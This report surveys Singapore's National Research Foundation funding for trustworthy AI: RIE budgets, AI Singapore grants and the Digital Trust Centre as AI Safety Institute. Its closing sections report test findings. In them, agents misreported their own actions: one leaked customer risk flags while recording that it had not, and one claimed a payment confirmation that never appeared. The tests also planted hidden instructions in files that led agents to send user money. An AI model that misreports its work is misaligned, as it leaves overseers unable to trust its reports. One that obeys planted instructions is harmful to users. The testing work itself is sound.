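# National Research Foundation Singapore as a funder of trustworthy-AI research

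## What the National Research Foundation is and how its money reaches researchers

The National Research Foundation (NRF) is a department of Singapore's Prime Minister's Office. It writes national policy for research and development, administers the public research budget, and funds large programmes and individual scientists. The bodies it funds include AI Singapore, the national AI programme that began in 2017, and the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), which has acted as the country's AI safety institute since 2024. Both support research on trustworthy AI, meaning AI that its makers or an outside tester can show to be safe, secure, fair, explainable and respectful of privacy. Singapore's official documents also use "trusted AI" and "responsible AI" for much the same thing.

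### Origins and leadership

Singapore has had five-year technology plans since 1991, but until 2006 separate ministries and agencies largely ran their own research. That year, the government of Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, set up NRF to bring the work under one national strategy and to support a new research council chaired by the prime minister. The five-year budget more than doubled, from S$6 billion for 2001–2005 to S$13.5 billion for 2006–2010.

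Lee, now Senior Minister, still chairs that council, the Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council. Its members are Singaporean ministers and leading figures in science, technology and industry from around the world, and its formal role is to advise the government, according to the National Research Foundation's *RIE2030 Press Release 2030*. In practice, five-year plans go through the council before they are made public. The council endorsed the current plan at its fifteenth meeting on 5 December 2025 (BioSpectrum Asia, *Singapore unveils S$37 billion RIE2030 Plan to advance research and innovation*, 2025), and Lee announced the budget at a press conference the same day.

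NRF has its own chairman, Heng Swee Keat, a former deputy prime minister. He still held the post in October 2026, when *Singapore is a launchpad, part of Asean's deep tech and AI advancement* (Tan, 2026) covered a talk he gave to a business audience. The senior civil servant is Tan Chorh Chuan, permanent secretary for National Research and Development. John Lim was chief executive when the current plan came out, according to the Economic Development Board (EDB), the government's investment promotion agency.

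### The five-year plans

Since 2011 the budget has been called the Research, Innovation and Enterprise (RIE) plan. The government aims to spend about 1% of gross domestic product on it, and says it has done so for nearly two decades. The totals below come from the National Research Foundation's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030 Plan*.

| Period | Plan | Budget (S$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
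| 1991–1995 | National Technology Plan 1995 | 2 |
| 1996–2000 | Science & Technology Plan 2000 | 4 |
| 2001–2005 | Science & Technology Plan 2005 | 6 |
| 2006–2010 | Science & Technology Plan 2010 | 13.5 |
| 2011–2015 | RIE2015 | 16 |
| 2016–2020 | RIE2020 | 19 |
| 2021–2025 | RIE2025 | 28 |
| 2026–2030 | RIE2030 | 37 |

The periods follow Singapore's financial year, so RIE2025 ran from April 2021 to March 2026. It started with S$25 billion and received another S$3 billion in 2024. The government released the RIE2030 total in December 2025, and NRF published the full plan on 31 August 2026.

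At the outset NRF has allocated about S$31 billion of the RIE2030 money and held back S$6 billion. Of the reserve, S$5 billion is "White Space" funding for needs that nobody has foreseen, and S$1 billion is for research infrastructure. The allocated part breaks down as follows:

- S$10.8 billion for research with a set mission, in four "domains";
- S$8.9 billion for the core capabilities of universities and government research institutes;
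- S$7.5 billion for innovation and enterprise, such as support for start-ups;
- S$3.5 billion for developing talent.

Health takes the largest share of the domain money, at S$4.7 billion. AI, quantum technology and digital security belong to the smallest domain, Smart Nation and Digital Economy, with S$1.2 billion. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) led this domain under RIE2025, so a policy ministry, as well as NRF, had a say in what the AI money was for.

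That S$1.2 billion is a poor guide to what AI researchers will eventually receive. The same domain started RIE2025 with S$0.6 billion and ended with an estimated S$2 billion, according to the National Research Foundation's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025 Report*. The increase came largely from RIE2025's White Space reserve, which the government spent in full, partly on AI and quantum technology. AI spending also falls under other headings, including health and the universities' core funding.

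### From the plan to a project

The AI-for-Science initiative, a scheme for using AI to speed up research in other fields, is a convenient example of how NRF money reaches researchers, because NRF has named the funded projects. The details are in NRF's *NRF announces eight inaugural projects under the AI-for-Science (AI4S) Initiative* (2026).

1. The government commits the RIE budget. Under RIE2025, the dollar sat in the line for core capabilities in universities and research institutes.
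2. NRF creates a programme and gives it a ceiling. It announced AI-for-Science in October 2024 and set aside S$120 million.
3. Researchers compete for the money. The usual instrument is a grant call, a competition in which a funder publishes themes and a spending limit and researchers submit proposals. AI-for-Science has two sizes of award: Challenge grants for larger projects and Catalytic grants for small exploratory ones.
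4. A host institution takes on the winning project. For the project called AI for Program Reasoning, the host is Imperial Global Singapore, the overseas research hub of Imperial College London, and the National University of Singapore (NUS) co-leads the work.
5. The research team spends the dollar on building tools that check whether software does what its authors intended.

Most of the trustworthy-AI research that NRF funds gets its money through a national programme or a centre that NRF funds with a partner agency. AI Singapore, for example, is a national programme that receives NRF money and runs its own grant calls. NRF and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the statutory board that leads on AI safety policy, jointly fund the Digital Trust Centre, which NTU hosts. The figure NRF announces for a programme covers administration, training and industry work as well as research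 grants, so adding up these figures would overstate spending on research.

AI for Program Reasoning is the closest of the eight Challenge projects to trustworthy AI. The team wants its tools to infer the purpose of undocumented software and, in the most demanding cases, to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. The test material includes network protocols, the algorithms that let distributed systems such as blockchains agree on shared data, and parts of the Linux kernel. The rationale is that AI now produces code faster than people can check it. The other seven projects concern energy materials, genomics, materials synthesis, mRNA vaccines, farming, catalysts and blood tests, so AI-for-Science is mostly a programme for using AI, with little work on making it safer.

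NRF's announcement did not give the size of each grant. Lee (2026), in *Singapore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors*, put the materials laboratory at S$10 million, which roughly indicates the scale of a Challenge grant. By August 2026 NRF had also awarded 11 Catalytic grants, and it thought it was too early to report results from either kind.

### Individual grants, cybersecurity and A*STAR

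NRF also funds researchers directly. Its Fellowship funds early-career researchers to start an independent group in Singapore, and its Investigatorship supports established scientists. During RIE2025, the two schemes attracted or retained 120 researchers across all fields. Few of them work on AI. NRF says its AI fellowships and investigatorships have attracted or retained four faculty members since 2020. A newer Postdoctoral Award offers a S$250,000 research grant and up to four years of salary, according to The Star's *Singapore commits record S$37bil to drive research, innovation and enterprise* (2025).

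Tao Dacheng holds an NRF Professorship at NTU, the individual award most clearly connected to trustworthy AI. The professorship scheme began in 2024 and recruits senior scientists from abroad. Tao studies the theory of deep learning: why large models learn, when they fail, how they memorise their training data, and how to make them more reliable and fair. An award like this is easy to miss in a search for safety funding because NRF classes it as talent development.

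An older route is the National Cybersecurity R&D Programme, which NRF began in 2013 with S$130 million for its first five years, well before it funded any centre for digital trust. Both lines of work are now part of the Smart Nation domain. In the RIE2030 plan, NRF assigns the Digital Trust Centre to develop and test technology for safe and trustworthy AI, and the cybersecurity programme to make AI systems harder to attack and use AI to defend other systems. These roles overlap, since a method for detecting a tampered model could reasonably belong to either.

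RIE2030 adds an AI Security Programme, one of two "signature" programmes in digital security. It covers attacks on AI models, defenders' use of AI to spot intrusions, and attackers' use of AI. Only the first is about the trustworthiness of the AI system in a strict sense. The plan's budget chapter has no separate line for the programme.

The Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR) is a statutory board of the Ministry of Trade and Industry and is not under NRF. It runs its own laboratories, whereas NRF mainly plans and funds research. The two are closely linked, as Tan Chorh Chuan, the permanent secretary who oversees national research, also chairs A*STAR. A*STAR's Centre for Frontier AI Research does basic work on AI methods, including how to make them safe and robust, in the same field as the university groups that NRF supports.

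A*STAR receives money from the RIE plan in two ways. Its institutes share the core capabilities funding with the universities, an estimated S$9.4 billion in total over RIE2025. A*STAR scientists also compete for NRF's own awards. A*STAR hosts two of the eight Challenge projects in AI-for-Science, on mRNA vaccines and catalysts, and one of the NRF Professors works there. These competitive awards are clearly NRF grants, while the core funding is better described as part of the national budget that NRF administers. The RIE2025 report contains no figure for how much core funding goes to the Centre for Frontier AI Research.

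### What NRF reports about results

On 31 August 2026 NRF published a 68-page account of RIE2025 together with the new plan. It is the first such detailed document for any RIE plan, as Abdullah (2026), in *Singapore's RIE2025 plan saw more business spending, more jobs created in R&D*, noted. The headline results are economic, and most of them come from a national survey of companies and research bodies:

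| Measure | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Business spending on R&D | S$5.5 billion | S$9.0 billion |
| Business spending per S$1 of public research spending | S$1.48 | S$1.87 |
| Companies doing R&D | 855 | 1,030 |
| Industry R&D jobs | 24,466 | 32,509 |

Companies spent S$1.48 on research for every S$1 of public research spending in 2018, and S$1.87 in 2023. Foreign firms account for about S$3.1 billion of the S$3.5 billion rise in business spending, and local firms for the rest.

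These numbers are weak evidence of what RIE2025 itself achieved. The plan began in April 2021, so the baseline is three years too early, and the series stops more than two years before the plan ended. NRF acknowledges the time lag and that the results reflect earlier plans and wider government policy. The trade ministry did make a proper comparison for one programme, T-Up, which let companies borrow research staff. It found that participants had 44.3% higher revenue and 21.9% higher employment than similar companies that did not take part.

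NRF judges research quality by university rankings and citations. Singapore's papers drew 77% more citations than the world average for their fields in 2025, barely changed from 76% more in 2020. The country ranked first or second in the world in AI research on the same kind of measure between 2020 and 2025. Citations show that other researchers use the work, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a testing method catches a dangerous failure or whether any company has adopted it.

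NRF is fairly open about its commercial weaknesses. University licensing income is far below that of leading American universities, and a fund for developing technology ahead of industry demand had mixed results, because companies could not see the value and researchers paid too little attention to what companies needed. *Singapore's inaugural RIE2025 report card shows business R&D spending up 64%* (Low, 2026) also points to the gap between research and commercial success. The Auditor-General's Office carried out a thematic audit of RIE2025 grants, and NRF and A*STAR responded in A*STAR's *Joint Statement In Response To Findings In AGO's Thematic Audit*.

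The National Research Foundation estimates that 7% of the RIE2025 budget, about S$2 billion, went to initiatives with an explicit link to AI. The estimate includes AI-for-Science and a medical AI model as well as the National AI R&D Plan, and some of the money will reach researchers only during RIE2030. Neither the RIE2025 report nor the budget chapter of the RIE2030 plan gives a separate figure for trustworthy AI, and the RIE2025 report does not mention the Digital Trust Centre.

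## AI Singapore and its grants for trusted AI, from 2017

When NRF announced AI Singapore on 3 May 2017, trustworthy AI was a very small part of the plan. The programme was then called AI.SG, and NRF said it would invest up to S$150 million in it over five years. MDDI's *AI.SG* (2017) listed three objectives:

- use AI on problems that affect society and industry, such as rush-hour traffic and the health of an ageing population;
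- invest in research that could lead to the next wave of scientific advances;
- spread the use of AI in industry through 100 projects for real users, starting with finance, healthcare and city management.

NRF addressed trustworthiness only under the second objective, where it gave "explainable" AI (systems whose reasons a person can follow) as one example of research it might support. The case for the programme was mainly economic. Annexes to IMDA's *AI.SG* (2017) describe a worldwide race for AI talent in which Singapore could find niches if it moved quickly. They also point out that most local companies could not afford their own AI programme.

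### Partners, money and leaders

Six public bodies launched the programme: NRF, the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, the EDB, IMDA, the start-up investor SGInnovate, and Integrated Health Information Systems, which ran technology for public healthcare. Four universities and A*STAR supplied the researchers, according to OpenGov Asia's *Deepening national AI capabilities* (2018).

The group in charge is smaller now. According to MDDI's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026), MDDI, IMDA and NRF drive the programme. NUS has long been the host, and NTU is now listed as a second host on AI Singapore's website. Researchers at both universities also compete for AI Singapore's grants.

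AI Singapore, whose original budget was S$150 million, received a second phase of funding around 2020. By January 2026 the government had committed more than S$500 million to AI research and development through it, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). Like the original budget, that total includes training and industry work.

Ho Teck Hua, a deputy president of NUS at the time of the launch, was executive chairman of AI Singapore from 2017 until 30 June 2026. Under Ho, Laurence Liew built up the industry and apprenticeship programmes, and Leslie Teo led the work on language models. Christian Wolfrum, the provost of NTU and a former vice president for research at ETH Zurich, took over as executive chairman on 1 July 2026. MDDI wants Wolfrum to help make Singapore a hub for "trusted and impactful AI". Wolfrum's statement on taking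 the job was about companies that put AI at the core of their products, and did not mention trust or safety.

### Research grants from 2018 to 2021

AI Singapore made 19 awards through its first four research calls. Judging by their titles, four of the awards were clearly about trustworthy AI, and all four came in the first two years.

| Year of call | Awards | Clearly about trustworthy AI |
|---|---|---|
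| 2018 | 8 | 2 (explaining model decisions; privacy and transparency) |
| 2019 | 6 | 2 (explanations; attacks on machine learning) |
| 2020 | 1 | 0 |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 |

The 2018 winners ranged from AI Singapore's *Conversational Question Answering* project to brain-inspired computer hardware. The most relevant was AI Singapore's *PAT-AI* (Privacy-Aware Transparency for AI), led by Yair Zick, then at NUS. Zick wanted to know how to explain an automated decision to the people it affects while protecting the privacy of those whose data the system holds.

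*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) showed that these two aims can conflict. The paper used a membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on patients with a certain disease, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The attacker normally sees only the model's predictions, but in this study also saw explanations, which score how much each feature of the input mattered to the result. One common family of explanations, computed by tracing the output back through the network, leaked a significant amount of information about individual training records. The scores carry statistical information about the model's decision boundary near an input, and this can differ between records the model has trained on and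 records it has not. A regulator who requires explanations may therefore be weakening privacy without realising it.

AI Singapore also funded large "grand challenges", which start from a practical problem and release money in two stages. The first, AI in Health, drew 11 proposals, and AI Singapore picked three. Each could receive up to S$5 million over two years in the first stage, and up to S$20 million more if it went on to the second, according to NUS's *AI Singapore AI in Health Grand Challenge*. One of the three aimed to provide explainable AI for community healthcare. The others, including AI Singapore's *An end-to-end Adaptive AI-Assisted 3H Care (A3C) system*, were about managing chronic disease. The challenge was mainly meant to get AI into clinics, and explainability was one way to do that.

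AI Singapore's main research call did not fund any project aimed squarely at trust in 2020 or 2021. The 2020 call funded only the "Other Me", an assistant built into smart glasses that could help someone assemble furniture or train a surgeon. NUS Computing (2021) announced S$9.9 million for the project over four years. Trustworthy AI is one of the winning laboratory's three lines of research, but its director said the grant was for another, interactive AI. The four awards of 2021, among them AI Singapore's *Self-aware Continuous Learning Models*, dealt with how machines learn. Some of this work may make systems more reliable as a by-product, since a model that recognises unfamiliar data, for example, is less likely to be confidently wrong.

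### Misinformation, deletion and robustness

Trust became a more regular theme from late 2022. The calls differed widely in size:

| Call | Subject related to trustworthy AI | Limit per project | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research call 2022 | Misinformation; removing personal data from models | S$5 million | 5 years |
| Robust AI Grand Challenge, 2022 | Attacks on the vision of self-driving vehicles | S$4 million in stage one | 3 years |
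| Governance call 2023 | Whether AI deserves trust, and whether people will trust it | S$300,000 or S$800,000 | 3 years |
| Research call 2024 | Misinformation | S$1 million | 3 years |
| Singapore–South Korea call 2025 | Deepfake detection | S$1.5 million for the Singapore side | 3 years |
| Research-Governance Joint Call 2025 | Discrimination, copyright, social resilience, control of agents | S$1.2 million | 3 years |

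Researchers answering the 2022 research call had to choose one of four "visions". Two of them, AI for science and "omnitasking" (helping people do several jobs at once), had little to do with trustworthiness. The other two were about detecting false information and removing a person's data from an AI system.

A model trained on someone's record may still carry traces of it after the record is deleted from a database. The sure way to remove them is to retrain the model from scratch without the record, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. AI Singapore (2024) asked for less demanding removal methods, with theoretical guarantees where possible, and for ways to audit whether a company had carried out a deletion request. The same methods could remove data that an attacker had planted. The winning NUS team received S$2.6 million, and another NUS team received S$4.2 million for omnitasking,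 according to NUS's *External Grants*. Both grants run until March 2029.

The 2022 call was also slow. AI Singapore announced it in December 2022 but did not release the results until fourteen months later, in February 2024, partly because it had trouble scheduling its evaluation panel. That is a long time to choose projects in a field that moves as fast as AI, and the projects then run for another five years.

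The Robust AI Grand Challenge had a much more exact target. AI Singapore designed it with a research directorate of the defence ministry and DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation. They asked for vision systems for autonomous vehicles that could recover at least 80% of their original accuracy after a physical attack, such as an altered road sign that a camera misreads. A system that normally classifies 90% of signs correctly would have to classify at least 72% correctly under attack. This is a good research target because teams can compare results on it, but it would be a poor safety standard, since a car that only just met it would still misread more than a quarter of the signs under attack.

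AI Singapore's *S$20M research funding to address challenges* (2023) reported that three of the seven teams that applied won funding in July 2023. One NTU team proposed a "moving target defence", which keeps changing the AI models a vehicle uses so that an attacker cannot prepare for any one of them. A team at NUS is working on a network that adjusts its own behaviour in real time, and a second NTU team is generating realistic scenes for testing attacks and defences. Together, the three awards were worth up to S$12 million, one of AI Singapore's largest commitments to trustworthy AI, and came out of a partnership with the military. The second stage offers up to S$5 million over two years to adapt the work for both civilian and defence use.

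In its next research call, in 2024, AI Singapore kept only the misinformation theme and cut the limit per project by 80%. Its call with South Korea, *AI for Deepfake Detection* (2025), was narrower still and offered funding to a single team with a lead researcher in each country.

### Governance grants

AI Singapore has a separate governance branch, whose grants are smaller and mostly suit social scientists. *AI Governance Pillar Research Grant Call 2023* (2023) had two themes, "Should we trust AI?" and "Will we trust AI?". Research on the first aims to reduce risks from AI and make it fairer or safer, while research on the second studies what makes people willing to use it. It matters which theme a grant supports, because helping people to trust a system doesn't benefit them if the system is unreliable.

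Most of the governance awards AI Singapore has listed are of the second kind. They include the ATTAIN*SG project on public trust in self-driving vehicles, and studies of trust in AI at work and of Singaporeans' attitudes to AI. A government can learn from their results when people rely on AI too much or too little, but not whether a particular system works.

The 2023 call did include harder questions about testing. AI Singapore asked how a fairness test should handle values that people dispute or that change over time, and what to do when a mathematical definition of fairness differs from the public's. It also asked whether labelling AI-generated content reduces harm. The dates of one S$500,000 project, on trustworthy language models for Singapore governance, match the call. It runs from January 2024 to December 2026, according to DeCLaRe Lab's *Funded Projects*.

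### The 2025 joint call

In April 2025 the research and governance branches ran a call together for the first time. In 2023 AI Singapore had favoured proposals that crossed disciplines. Now it required them, and each proposal had to pair technical AI experts with researchers from the social sciences, humanities or arts. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* had four themes:

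- **Discrimination in life opportunities.** Automated decisions can repeat the bias in historical data. Projects could define and measure fairness, detect bias and trace its source, or fit systems to the values of a society or an organisation.
- **Copyright issues.** This covered the use of protected work in training, AI output that infringes copyright, and ways to pay creators fairly.
- **Social resilience.** AI can support communities, but it can also spread falsehoods and deepen divisions. Topics included cultural awareness, regulation, and the effects of AI on skills and relationships.
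- **Control of agents.** Agents are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, and AI Singapore expected them increasingly to operate robots and connected devices. The topics were alignment and safety, communication, and evaluation and trust.

The fourth theme is the closest AI Singapore has come to the concerns of AI safety researchers, who worry about capable systems acting against the wishes of the people in charge. The calls of 2022, 2023 and 2024 had no such theme. The pairing rule also suits this theme, because an engineer can measure how often an agent exceeds its instructions, but lawyers and policymakers need to decide who is responsible when it does.

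Applicants could submit from 22 May to 22 July 2025. AI Singapore planned to announce the winners in November, for projects starting on 1 January 2026. Its website has pages listing winners of the research and governance calls, but its menu shows no such page for the joint call, so it is hard to tell how many projects won or whether any are about agents.

Each project could receive up to S$1.2 million, with at most S$900,000 for the technical team and S$300,000 for its partners. These limits include 30% for indirect costs, the university's overheads for things like space, administration and support staff. AI Singapore did not spell out in the call what the 30% is a percentage of. In the rules for its 2022 and 2023 calls, however, indirect costs do not apply to research scholarships, which are a type of direct cost. That exception makes most sense if the university adds 30% on top of the other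 direct costs. On this reading, the amount left for research is the limit divided by 1.3:

| Team | Limit | Left for research | Overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | S$900,000 | S$692,000 | S$208,000 |
| Social sciences, humanities or arts | S$300,000 | S$231,000 | S$69,000 |
| Both | S$1,200,000 | S$923,000 | S$277,000 |

If the 30% were instead a share of the whole grant, research would get S$840,000 and overheads S$360,000. Under the first reading, a project that spent S$200,000 on scholarships, which carry no overhead, would have about S$969,000 for research, including the scholarships.

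The second team's S$231,000 comes to about S$77,000 a year over three years, slightly less than the S$80,400 annual stipend AI Singapore pays a Singaporean PhD fellow. The social-science team is a required partner, but its funding covers roughly one junior researcher.

### Fellowships and training

The PhD fellowship is the talent scheme with the clearest link to trustworthy AI. AI Singapore (2026) offers up to four years of tuition fees and a monthly stipend of S$6,300 to S$6,700, depending on the student's nationality or residence status. Two of its five suggested themes are relevant, one on trustworthy and explainable AI and the other on privacy. Students choose among the themes, so how much of the funding goes to trustworthy AI depends on their interests and those of their supervisors.

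Each fellow must publish at least four papers as main author in leading journals or conferences. This target has the same weakness as NRF's citation counts. Foreign students must also work for a company in Singapore for two years after graduating. AI Singapore's visiting professorships also build research capacity by bringing in senior AI researchers from abroad.

AI Singapore's industry schemes aim to get AI into use. In 100 Experiments, a company brings a problem that off-the-shelf software cannot solve, and AI Singapore matches it with researchers. According to OpenGov Asia, as of 2018 AI Singapore matched the company's spending up to S$250,000, and the expected result was a basic working product within 9 to 18 months rather than a paper. The AI Apprenticeship Programme trains engineers, partly through work on such projects, and AI for Everyone is an introductory course for the public.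 These schemes do not fund research on how to test AI better, though they may well improve reliability, since a good engineer will test a system before handing it over.

### Software and the SEA-LION models

AI Singapore has also released open-source software. TagUI automates repetitive computer work such as filling in forms, and PeekingDuck helps developers build computer vision applications. Both tools are meant to help people adopt AI. Synergos is more relevant to trust because it supports federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together while each keeps its data on its own computers. They share only the changes their data makes to the model, and a central server combines these into a new version.

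Hospitals could use this to build a joint diagnostic model without exchanging patient records. This does not guarantee privacy, because the finished model can still leak information about its training data, which membership inference attacks exploit. AI Singapore has also funded research on this, through a small 2019 grant for a project on efficient and secure collaborative AI.

AI Singapore's best-known product is SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of open-source language models first released in 2023. The models are part of the S$70 million National Multimodal LLM Programme, which AI Singapore runs with IMDA and A*STAR. That sum would fund 58 projects at the maximum grant size in the 2025 joint call. Companies that have adopted the models include the Indonesian technology group GoTo.

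AI Singapore built the October 2025 version of SEA-LION from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and improved its handling of languages such as Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, The Nation reported. This is much cheaper than training a large model from nothing, which is a good reason for a small country to do it. But AI Singapore did not choose the data or methods behind the original model, so although it can test the result and train it further, it cannot vouch for everything that went into it. SEA-LION is mostly an investment in capability and adoption, although a model that handles Thai or Tamil properly is also less likely to mislead the people who speak them.

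### Projects delivered and engineers trained

MDDI, which helps run AI Singapore alongside NRF, credits the programme with more than 300 AI projects and with training close to 500 Singaporean AI engineers. These figures come from its announcement thanking Ho Teck Hua. The original aim was 100 projects, so the programme has delivered three times as many, though over nine years and with a much larger budget.

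There seems to be no independent public evaluation to compare with these totals. The trade ministry's study of T-Up, which compared participating companies with similar ones that stayed out, would be a good model. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how many of the 300 projects companies would have paid for anyway, or how many of the engineers would have gone into AI anyway. The totals also don't measure how many of the systems are still in use. They are even less informative about trustworthiness, since a project counts whether or not anyone checked the finished system for bias or security flaws.

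## The Digital Trust Centre and the AI Safety Institute, from 2022

The Digital Trust Centre initially focused more on privacy and data sharing than on AI safety. In July 2021 NRF and IMDA promised S$50 million over five years for "digital trust". According to Aw's *Singapore to invest in and grow digital trust capabilities*, the money was for ways to analyse data without exposing it, decentralised identity, and tests that give people confidence in digital products.

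IMDA chose NTU to host the centre, and Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, announced the choice on 1 June 2022. The RIE2025 plan funded the centre, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022). Funding began on 1 October 2022 and the centre opened a month later. Its executive director is Lam Kwok Yan, who was an associate vice-president of NTU at the time of the announcement.

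### What the S$50 million pays for

The centre works on "trust technology", Singapore's official term for tools that protect privacy, verify identity or check how a system behaves. It has four lines of work:

- research grants, for which universities and research institutes compete;
- innovation grants, which help academics and companies turn research into products;
- a sandbox, where companies can try out the technology on data-sharing problems before relying on it;
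- training for at least 100 researchers and engineers.

The centre is therefore both a recipient of NRF money and a funder. Its S$50 million over five years averages S$10 million a year for all four lines. For comparison, AI Singapore committed up to S$12 million to three projects on the vision of self-driving vehicles. NRF and IMDA announced their contribution as a single sum, so NRF's share is unclear.

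Much of the original programme concerned privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations learn from their combined data without handing the data over. Secret sharing, one of the simplest, would let three hospitals work out how many patients with a rare disease they have in total without any of them revealing its own count.

1. Each hospital splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it. A hospital with 12 patients might pick 40, −35 and 7.
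2. It keeps one of these numbers and sends one to each of the other hospitals.
3. Each hospital adds up the three numbers it now holds and publishes the subtotal.
4. The three subtotals add up to the combined count. If the other hospitals have 30 and 8 patients, the answer is 50.

Each hospital learns the total but sees only a meaningless fragment of every other hospital's count. The method works only if every hospital follows the rules, since one could publish a false subtotal and make the total wrong. One NTU project associated with the centre, "Verifiable computation in the face of malicious adversaries", appears from its title to deal with this kind of cheating.

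The centre's first international project was also about privacy. In June 2022 IMDA signed an agreement with CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise in AI, with the Digital Trust Centre as implementation partner. The partners wanted to show that companies could use data from several organisations and countries without breaking privacy rules, and to use what they learned to help develop international standards.

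### Becoming the AI Safety Institute

On 22 May 2024 IMDA gave the centre a second role as Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four research areas for the institute: testing and evaluation, safe design and deployment of models, "content assurance" (managing the risks of AI-generated content), and governance.

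The institute is a partnership. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, IMDA has overall charge, develops policy, and represents Singapore in dealings with other governments and institutes. The Digital Trust Centre leads research and shares the technical testing with IMDA.

The new role probably didn't bring much new money. The institute names only one grant, the S$50 million from 2022, and the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* names the same one. IMDA may well have added staff or funds from its own budget, but NRF's contribution seems to have been to the existing centre.

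The institute lists a mixture of old and new research. Singapore AISI's *About us* page on NTU's website lists six projects, three at NTU, two at A*STAR and one at NUS. They include projects on fairness testing, hallucination, image generators that produce toxic content, and ways to evaluate explanations. The institute's research topics include automated attacks on language models and watermarks for AI-generated media. Another topic, giving language models specialist knowledge, is mainly about making them more useful.

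### AI Verify and Project Moonshot

Two of Singapore's best-known testing tools are IMDA's work, not NRF projects. IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission developed AI Verify, a framework and software toolkit that companies can use to show how their AI systems perform. They launched it in 2022, after ten companies had helped test it. IMDA names NRF as a funder of the Digital Trust Centre, but not of AI Verify.

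The AI Verify Foundation is now building a market for testing around such tools. Its *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* reports that the foundation's Global AI Assurance Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. For example, the company Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that helps junior doctors at Changi General Hospital look up clinical guidelines. Also in May 2026, Teo announced a programme to accredit independent testers. The foundation's sandbox is separate from the Digital Trust Centre's, which is for data-sharing technology.

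Project Moonshot is IMDA's open-source tool for evaluating language models. The safety institute uses it in its own tests, so NRF-funded researchers and IMDA's software end up in the same project.

### Testing agents in nine languages

Singapore and the United Kingdom each led half of a joint exercise testing AI agents, with institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. Singapore's half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's covered cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results.

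The participants took tasks from public test sets, added some written in Kenya, and translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Each language had 156 tasks of three kinds. Some requests were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were harmless requests that involved a trap, such as a file of draft tweets, one of which contained a password.

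Singapore ran two models as agents, using simulated tools to prevent real-world harm. Human annotators marked the full record of what each agent did, and two other models judged the same records.

The larger agent passed 46% of tasks on average, and between 33% and 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but there was no consistent pattern across languages. In the institutes' previous exercise, which tested conversation only, the best pass rates were about 99%.

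These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate the tools, and in English the agents failed to execute about 30% of the harmless tasks. The test also used only one run per model and language, and some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues emphasise the lessons about method more than the scores, which seems right.

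The most useful of those lessons is that the AI judges often disagreed with the human annotators. The better judge disagreed on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case, a judge identified that the agent had started a harmful task but still classified the result as an outright refusal. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A developer who relies on an AI judge to check a product in those languages could miss many failures.

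### Testing for leaks in everyday work

The joint exercise used fairly artificial tools. For their next test, the Singapore and Korean institutes built more realistic workplaces, with email, calendars, databases and code repositories, and removed the attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent would leak data while doing an ordinary job for an honest user.

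Each institute designed six tasks. In one of Singapore's, the agent has to schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that previous meeting include a reminder to decide whether to sue the other company. A good agent sends the reminder only to people in its own company.

The institutes agreed on the tasks and scoring criteria but built their test environments independently. Each ran three models ten times on all 12 tasks, which makes 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and also judged the results, answering yes-or-no questions such as whether an email contained an access key. "Correct" means that the agent did the job, and "safe" means that it handled the data properly. The run counts in the report give these totals for the 12 tasks together:

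| Agent | Test environment | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singapore | 54% | 49% | 19% |
| A | Korea | 56% | 49% | 18% |
| B | Singapore | 66% | 81% | 48% |
| B | Korea | 51% | 77% | 33% |
| C | Singapore | 57% | 46% | 21% |
| C | Korea | 47% | 43% | 23% |

The agents did much better on individual criteria, meeting roughly 74% to 94% of those for correctness and 80% to 100% of those for safety, so most failed runs missed only a few. This is expected with a long checklist, because an agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria will meet all ten only about 35% of the time. The stricter measure is more relevant for sensitive data, since one leaked password is enough to do damage.

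Completing a task did not show that an agent had handled data well. In one task, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. In Singapore's environment, agents A and C met every correctness criterion in every run, but neither had a fully safe run. Agent B met every safety criterion, but would have ranked last if the test had measured only whether customers got their delivery updates.

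Agents' reports of their own behaviour were also unreliable. One agent worked out that it must not tell a customer about internal risk flags on the account, then disclosed the flags and recorded that it had not. Another claimed to see a payment confirmation that never appeared, and added the unconfirmed flights to the user's calendar. An auditor who read only the final messages would have missed both failures.

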